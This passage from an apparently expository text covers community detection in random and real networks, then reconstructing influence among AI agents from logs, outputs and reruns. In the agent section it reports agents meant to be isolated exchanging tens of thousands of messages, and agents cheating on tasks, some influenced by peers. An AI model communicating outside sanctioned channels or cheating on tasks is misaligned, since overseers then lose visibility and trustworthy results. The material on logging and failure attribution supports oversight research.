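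Simulating from the fitted model is a more general check. Decelle and colleagues fitted four groups to the club, generated artificial networks with the same parameters, and then fitted different numbers of groups to both. The score mostly levelled off at four groups for the artificial networks but kept improving for the real club, so the club has structure that a four-group model leaves out. *A goodness-of-fit test for stochastic block models* (2014) gives a formal test of whether a given number of communities is adequate.

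### Communities in purely random networks

The opposite error is to report communities that don't exist. The most popular methods search for the division with the highest modularity, which is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance:

$$q=\sum_A\left[\frac{e(A)}{m}-\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total number of links, $e(A)$ is the number inside group $A$, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of its members' link counts. Moore divided a random network into equal halves with 38 of its 300 links crossing between them, which gives a modularity of $262/300-1/2$, or 0.37.

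*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) explains where such scores come from. If we link each pair of 200 people with probability 0.02, we get about 400 links. If we then divide the people at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 links. But there are more than $10^{150}$ such divisions, and typically at least one has about 36 links inside each group. That division has a modularity of about 0.49, even though the network has no communities.

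A larger network doesn't remove the problem. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) surveys the proven results. If the average number of links $d$ stays fixed above one, the modularity of a random network stays above some positive constant however many people it has. It falls only as $d$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, which is slower than the $d^{-2/3}$ that Guimerà and colleagues had estimated. Katarzyna Rybarczyk and Małgorzata Sulkowska proved an upper limit of $3.06/\sqrt d$, so with an average of 100 links per person, chance alone almost never produces a score above 0.31.

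McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division of any network has an average modularity below zero. Almost any division that a search finds will score higher than that, so comparing it with random divisions is likely to give a false positive. The observer should instead generate random networks in which everyone has the same number of links as in the real one, and run the same search on each. A network without any structure would have a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of 99 such random networks.

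Even a significant modularity score doesn't show that the groups are real. Suppose 10,000 people stand in a circle, each linked to the nearest 50 on either side. Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives the best division a modularity of about 0.90, far above the limit for a random network with 100 links per person. But the circle has no natural boundaries, and shifting every group ten places around it would give an equally good division.

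Modularity can also hide real groups. Suppose a network with a million links contains two cliques of 32 people, connected to each other by a single link and to nobody else. McDiarmid and Skerman prove a theorem which implies that the division with the highest modularity always merges the two cliques, because together they have fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ links, or about 1,414 when $m$ is a million. If the link between them were a recording error, removing it would separate them. *Bayan Algorithm* (2022) can maximise modularity exactly as well as approximately, but an exact maximum can still contain both kinds of error.

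When the true answer is unknown, people often run a method several times and trust the result if the runs agree. Pizzorno (2026), in *Quality, Stability, and Selection*, tested this on simulated networks with overlapping communities. For three of four methods, agreement between runs generally tracked accuracy while the communities were detectable. Once they were undetectable, one method's runs agreed almost perfectly at some settings even though its accuracy was zero, because it usually returned the same meaningless answer. Pizzorno also tested four quality scores. One of them, a version of modularity for overlapping communities, was always higher for an answer that merged some of the true communities than for the true communities themselves.

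### Comparing methods on real networks

*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, 2018) compares 16 community detection methods on 572 real networks, including social, biological and economic ones. On the same network, some methods found ten times as many communities as others.

To judge the results without knowing the true communities, they removed some links at random before running each method. They then measured how well the communities predicted the removed links, and how well they described the remaining ones. No method can do both perfectly. A perfect description gives a low score to every pair without a visible link, and the removed links are among those pairs. A method that describes well but predicts badly is overfitting, which means it treats noise as structure. These are some of their verdicts on the 11 methods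 that they tested in this way:

| Method | Predicting removed links | Describing visible links | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Poor | Good | Overfits |
| Modularity, by message passing | Poor | Poor | Underfits |
| Non-backtracking eigenvectors | Moderate | Moderate | Overfits some networks, underfits others |
| Degree-corrected block model, shortest description | Very good | Moderate | Fits well |

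The last method chooses the communities that give the shortest complete description of the network, so it adds a community only if that shortens the total description. It did best on average, but every method was among the best on some networks. Nearly all the methods did similarly well on social networks. The result for non-backtracking eigenvectors is a warning, because that method provably works down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold in the block model.

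Methods can also give different results because some search better than others. *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025) compared four algorithms that all look for the shortest description under the same block model. On real networks, three found descriptions of similar length and the fourth found longer ones. An observer relying on the fourth could reject a suitable model because of a poor search.

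Rankings also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. In Pizzorno's tests, one overlapping method was significantly more accurate than a standard non-overlapping one at its default settings. When Pizzorno chose its settings using other networks, as an observer who doesn't know the answer would have to do, the lead was no longer significant.

### Why recorded labels are not the truth

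Another common check is to compare the communities with something already known about the members, such as their employer or political party. *Community detection in networks* (2014) found a poor match for every method it tested. Researchers often blame the algorithm when the match is poor.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) give three other explanations for a poor match with the labels in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. The labels may have nothing to do with the links, the labels and the communities may reflect different aspects of the network, or the network may contain no detectable communities. The karate club illustrates the second case. An algorithm that separates leaders from followers fails to match the recorded factions, but it would look successful if Zachary had recorded only who the club's officers were.

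A good match with known labels can also mislead. Researchers came to treat recovering the left-leaning and right-leaning groups among the 2004 political blogs as a standard sign of a good method. Peel and colleagues report that a block model describes that network better if it subdivides both groups. Researchers overlooked the subdivisions partly because the two political labels fitted so well.

They also prove that different processes with different true communities can produce the same network, so the links alone can't determine which communities are the true ones. A second theorem states that every method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible community detection problems. That average gives equal weight to problems unlike anything in practice, so one method can still be better than another on networks of friendships or genes. The theorem implies that any such advantage must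 come from assumptions that suit that kind of network.

Labels are still useful, because an observer can test whether they are related to the links. Peel and colleagues measure how compactly a block model based on the labels describes the network, then shuffle the labels among the members many times and measure again. If the real labels almost always give a more compact description than the shuffled ones, they are related to the links. In simulations, the test detected such a relationship even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to recover from the links alone. An observer whose algorithm finds nothing can still learn whether, say, people's employers are related to who talks to whom.

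Another method starts from the labels and gradually allows more members to change groups. If the fit improves steadily, the communities are a refinement of the labels. If it stays level and then jumps, the labels and the communities describe different structures. In a network of friendships among lawyers, the path from the office labels to the best communities passed through a separate intermediate solution, while the path from the law school labels did not.

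### Small networks

The thresholds apply in the limit of very large networks, and in smaller ones accuracy changes gradually. At $d\lambda^2=0.95$, where recovery should be impossible with two communities, Ghandali's spectral method labelled 56.7% of people correctly in networks of 12,500, 54.9% in networks of 50,000 and 51.9% in networks of 200,000. A result slightly better than chance just below the threshold therefore doesn't contradict the theory. The theory can still be a good guide to quite small networks. Decelle and colleagues found that belief propagation came reasonably close to the best possible accuracy with only 128 people in four groups.

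Small size matters more for computation, because an exhaustive search may then be feasible. A search for a planted clique can start with one person and add only people linked to everyone chosen so far, so it visits only cliques. The table uses the formula for the expected number of accidental cliques, with half of all pairs linked, and assumes that a computer checks a billion cliques per second.

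| People | Smallest clique unlikely to occur by chance | Limit for message passing | Cliques of all sizes | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 19 | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 19 | 33 | $2.2\times10^{15}$ | 26 days |
| 10,000 | 22 | 61 | $2.3\times10^{20}$ | 7,000 years |

With 1,000 people, the gap has almost no practical effect, since a computer can find in minutes any clique larger than chance would produce. With 3,000, a hidden clique of 25 is in theory too small for message passing to find, but a search would find it in a month of computing. The search can also abandon any branch with too few candidates left to reach the target size, so it can handle larger problems.

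Exhaustive search for communities becomes impractical much sooner. There are about $5.5\times10^{11}$ ways to divide 40 people into two groups, and checking them all at a billion per second takes nine minutes. Each extra person doubles the time, so 60 people would take about 18 years.

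## Reconstructing who influences whom among AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Agents now work in teams and meet on public platforms. An observer may want to know which agents form a group, or whose messages changed what others did. Whether the observer could face a computational-statistical gap depends largely on what they can see.

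### What different observers see

| Observer | What they see | Closest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the agents | Everything each agent read and wrote | Testing a short list of possible influences |
| Payment provider | Who paid whom, and when | Hidden groups and communities |
| Reader of a public platform | Posts and replies, with times | Communities, and influence from changes over time |
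| Customer | Final outputs only | Markov random field |

Complete message logs make the search much smaller. If the logs show that an agent received messages from ten others, only 1,024 sets of senders could have influenced it. A computer can test them all, even if the agent responded to a complicated combination of messages.

An observer who sees only the agents' outputs has to treat every agent as a possible influence. Suppose an arbiter agent steps in whenever two other agents vote differently. If those two vote independently and each votes yes half the time, the arbiter's actions are uncorrelated with either vote alone, as in sparse parity. Finding the two voters among a million agents means checking up to $5\times10^{11}$ pairs, which takes about eight minutes at a billion pairs per second. If the arbiter followed the parity of three votes, the search would take about five years at the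 same rate.

Even complete message logs are not enough to determine who influenced whom. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the exposure graph, which records whose messages each agent received, from the influence graph, which records whose messages affected it. The influence graph contains only some of the exposure graph's links. In their model, each source has a score that depends on how much the agent hears from it and how central the source is. The source's share of the influence on the agent is proportional to that score raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how widely the agent spreads its attention.

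For three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares are 81%, 15% and 4% when $\beta=0.3$, but 39%, 33% and 29% when $\beta=3$. The exposure log is the same in both cases. The formula is an assumption, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments the software partly enforces it by selecting which messages each agent sees.

Logs can also miss channels that nobody planned. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

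### Two populations of a million agents

Suppose half of all pairs among a million agents interact, and 100 agents form a fully linked group. This group lies in the gap because fully linked groups that arise by chance have at most about 33 members, while the known fast algorithms can only find groups of several hundred or more. The best known method for finding a group this small would take more than half a million years.

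A little extra information can change that. Suppose a shared payment account reveals six of the members. Only about 15,600 outsiders have links to all six. By the large-network formulas, message passing can then find the remaining 94 members, and it would do so within seconds.

Connecting half of all pairs would also require an enormous amount of contact. An agent that contacted a new agent every second would need almost six days to reach half a million. Networks this dense are more likely when a link represents an indirect connection, such as posting in the same forum.

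*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of AI agents from Moltbook, a platform like Reddit where agents post, comment and vote. It links any two agents who had posted in the same forum. The 10,191 agents had about 32 million links, or 62% of all pairs. In a random network of that size and density, the largest clique to form by chance would have about 29 members, while message passing could find a hidden clique only if it had nearly 80.

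But this network is far from random, because most of its links come from one general forum, where everyone who posts is linked to everyone else who does. A clique of 8,000 agents alone would have about 32 million links. The observer can identify the clique's members from the forum's list of posts, without having to search for them in the network.

Price and colleagues gave each link between agents less weight when more agents had posted in the forum that produced it. Among the 100 agents with the greatest total weight, they found a near-clique of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. A random network with the same density would contain about $10^{26}$ cliques of 14, so the unweighted links would have been weak evidence of a group. The weights and account names such as XNO_Scout helped identify it.

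The situation is very different if each of the million agents has about ten random contacts. Each pair then has a link with probability $10^{-5}$, and the expected number of groups of four in which everyone is linked is

$$\binom{10^6}{4}\left(10^{-5}\right)^6\approx4\times10^{-8}.$$

A fully linked group of 20 agents contains 4,845 fully linked foursomes. To find the group, a computer can check every pair of each agent's contacts, about 50 million pairs in total, to see which are linked to each other. This takes a fraction of a second and finds 1,140 triangles inside the group and only about 170 elsewhere.

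A gap can remain in this sparse population if the pattern is fainter. If the agents belong to ten equal communities, chance alone would put 10% of an agent's contacts in its own community, and the Kesten–Stigum threshold corresponds to about 38%. Just below 38%, an exhaustive search could still do better than guessing, but no known fast algorithm does.

Price and colleagues also built a sparse network from comments, with 14,067 agents and about 15 links each. A random network with as many agents and links would have only about a 0.3% chance of containing four agents who are all linked to each other. But one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, and with agents this active, such groups form by chance. The null model should therefore keep each agent's number of links. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) uses such a null model and still finds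 much stronger communities than expected by chance.

### What the Moltbook studies measure

According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Moltbook has over two million registered agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count only about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

Many of these agents leave too little data for any algorithm to work with. In the 12 days that Price and colleagues studied, 46% of the 15,083 accounts they observed posted or commented only once, and a single action can't show a change in behaviour. The platform also hides who voted for what, and its public interface returned at most 100 comments per post.

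The number of communities depends partly on the method. Price and colleagues found 79 in the strongest tenth of the forum links and 56 in the comment network. They had raised a setting that favours smaller communities because the default gave only a few very large ones, and they did not establish how much the result depends on this choice.

Some studies, such as *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), rank agents by influence using PageRank, which gives an agent a high score when high-scoring agents comment on its posts. In Price and colleagues' data, PageRank correlates at 0.80 with the number of agents who commented on an agent's posts, so it mostly measures attention. An agent can attract many comments without changing what anyone does.

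Two agents may comment on the same posts because the platform's feed showed those posts to both, even if neither agent influenced the other. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classifies 67,836 first contacts between pairs of agents and finds that 86% happened when an agent came across a new, little-noticed post in its feed.

The content and timing of posts can reveal groups without a search for cliques. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looks for accounts with the same operator by checking for duplicate posts, shared active periods, similar names and replies to an account's own posts. It finds at least one of these signs for 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 14%. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted an identical message 2,411 times. A fully linked group of 136 would be very hard to find from its links in the dense population of a million, but sorting posts by text finds these accounts immediately.

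Such signs still need careful interpretation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flags 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66%, as coordinated inauthentic accounts. In an inspection of 200 of them, 94% of the flags were judged correct. But 98,504 of the accounts had posted several times less than a second apart, which on a platform for programs shows fast automatic posting, not a shared operator. The choice of signs probably explains part of the large difference between 14% and 66%.

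### Acting alike without influence

Copies of the same model can behave alike even if they have never communicated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on several sets of questions and finds that they often give the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, do so more often. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

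Models can coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models in games where players must make matching choices without exchanging messages. The models often did as well as humans or better. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. Matching behaviour among copies is therefore weak evidence of a hidden channel.

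The right baseline for judging influence is the agreement between agents that have the same task and no contact. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, so two answers drawn at random would both use that metaphor about 65% of the time. This agreement would seem remarkable to an observer who compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions.

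Schaeffer and colleagues show how much the null model matters, using an earlier study that counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.11, but 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas scored above 0.8. The earlier study's same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remained beyond that baseline.

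A shared model is a hidden trait that can make similarity look like influence, but an observer can often detect it. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports identifying the underlying model from conversation with 98% accuracy, and telling which of two system prompts (the standing instructions given to an agent) was in use 91% of the time. The observer can then compare agents with the same model and similar instructions. Other common causes can remain, such as a shared hourly schedule, which may lead agents to act at the same moment.

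In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to separate similarity from influence on Moltbook, using 100 days of data on about 179,000 agents. They measured how similar the posts in 42 forums were from week to week. Similarity rose significantly in 12 forums and fell significantly in eight. If agents were influencing each other's writing, those who stayed longest should have converged. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of 18 weeks, none of the converging forums still showed a significant increase.

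Newcomers' first posts, by contrast, already resembled those in the forum they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen different forum. Agents whose posts fitted their forum also stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that forums attract and keep similar agents, rather than making them similar.

The evidence on long-term members supports this conclusion better than the evidence on newcomers does. An agent may read a discussion before it first posts, so its first post could already reflect the forum's influence. The agents' system prompts, which could explain both their choice of forum and their style, were not public.

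Timing alone doesn't establish who influences whom. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studies people and agents who describe abstract shapes to one another. It counts one participant as influencing another when the second's next description moves closer to the first's. But two agents would also appear to influence each other if both drifted towards a description their shared model tends to produce. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) treats links between replies as evidence of association and calls for controlled simulations.

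### Experiments on influence

Experiments are much easier with agents than with people. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave agents a task they could cheat on and a peer whose behaviour the researchers controlled. With a silent peer, 62.9% of agents cheated. A message from a deviant peer raised this to 66.2%, and a message from an honest one lowered it to 55.7%.

These averages hide large differences between models. Among DeepSeek agents, 78% cheated with a silent peer, 98% after the deviant message and 45% after the honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the deviant message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini agents cheated nearly every time, whatever the peer did. A complete log would record the same exposure for the Claude and DeepSeek agents, but only the DeepSeek agents' behaviour changed.

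Eichhorn and colleagues tested whether agents would communicate without being told to. They asked five copies of a model to predict the same eight mathematical functions, giving each copy only eight observations per function. Some groups also had a message board. Agents running Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 messages per run, and their average score rose from 0.63 without the board to 0.94 with it, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages but gained only 0.10. Several other models posted messages with little or no gain, so the number of messages is a poor measure of their effect.

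### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

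These figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the logs contained only what the agents wrote, not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing information matters, using 220 failures with complete records:

| What the model judging the failure sees | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |
| Complete record | 62% | 28% |
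| Complete record, with tools to search it | 66% | 30% |
| The same, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, show that the limit can come entirely from missing information. They planted errors in simulated workflows and tested five models. With full records, the models found the step where the error began in 34–97% of cases. When the records included the order and type of events but not their content, the models still noticed almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

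In some tests, two runs with errors in different places produced the same visible record. No algorithm could tell these runs apart, however much time it had, so the correct answer was that the cause was unclear. Two of the five models still named a single cause every time.

Low accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of a computational barrier. A run with 100 steps has only 100 candidates for a single decisive mistake, and even checking all 4,950 pairs of steps would be feasible. The labels can also be debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 cases labelled by experts and allows several defensible explanations of the same failure.

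Larger benchmarks avoid that problem by inserting errors into successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of them, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures. But inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that in one part of this benchmark, choosing the last step that contains reasoning locates the error 99.7% of the time. A high score there may not carry over to natural failures.

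### Replaying a run

An observer of AI agents can restore the system to an earlier state, change one message and run it again. This can avoid the difficulty of sparse parity. Suppose an agent has read 1,000 yes-or-no messages, and its response matches the parity of ten of them 90% of the time, as the lamp did with its switches. If the observer reverses one message at a time and reruns the agent 15 times for each, the 15,000 reruns give about a 97% chance of finding all ten.

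The method depends on restoring the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

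Comparing copies only with one another would have missed this error, and so would checking only the final result, which was the same in every case. When a company offers a model only over the internet, exact replay may be impossible, and the observer then has to compare the results of many reruns with and without the change.

### Identifiers and logs

Several proposals would make this kind of evidence easier to collect. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers for agents, which could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for each copy of an agent, so that an observer can tell apart the actions of identical agents. It also recommends a record of the full chain of actions, messages and intermediate results.

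*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concludes that identifiers and times are insufficient without the content of inputs and results, which agrees with Zhu and Pu's experiment. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool that saves the complete text given to the model before each step, so researchers don't have to infer what the agent saw.

Keeping all these records has drawbacks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests storing complete logs for a set period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. It recommends removing sensitive details from the versions companies first share. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that leaked records could help attackers choose targets.

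Logs from different agents also have to be combined. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log. To follow one request, an engineer must join the logs of all the agents it reached. If the agents passed a common identifier along with the request, the engineer could match the entries directly. When the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the record.

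An outsider may see only the messages, not who sent them to whom. *Illusion* (2026) and *WebWeaver* (2026) study how much of a system's communication structure such an outsider could reconstruct, and treat that structure as something its owner may want to protect.

### Will the barriers matter?

None of these studies shows a computational-statistical gap in a deployed population of agents. The failures they report have other explanations, such as missing records, too few actions per agent, hidden similarity between agents, or weak judgement by the model reading the log.

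An observer with full access is likely to meet such a gap only rarely. Logs shorten the list of possible influences, and agents usually have few direct contacts. Text, timing and account details can identify part of a group, which makes the rest easier to find. The observer can also run experiments, which make joint influence much easier to work out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about records and experiments, but adds that in practice, visibility into agents is still limited.

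Computational barriers are most plausible for outsiders and in very large populations. A customer or regulator who sees only final outputs has no list of contacts and can't rerun the agents. A shared message board can expose every agent to thousands of others, which makes the list of possible influences long again. Agents may also respond to combinations of signals in ways that no single signal reveals, and some may deliberately hide their contacts. Reruns cost money, and the number needed grows with the number of messages to test.

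We need data to learn which of these conditions will be common. The dense Moltbook network is some reason not to assume the worst, because its density came from a forum that anyone could see.
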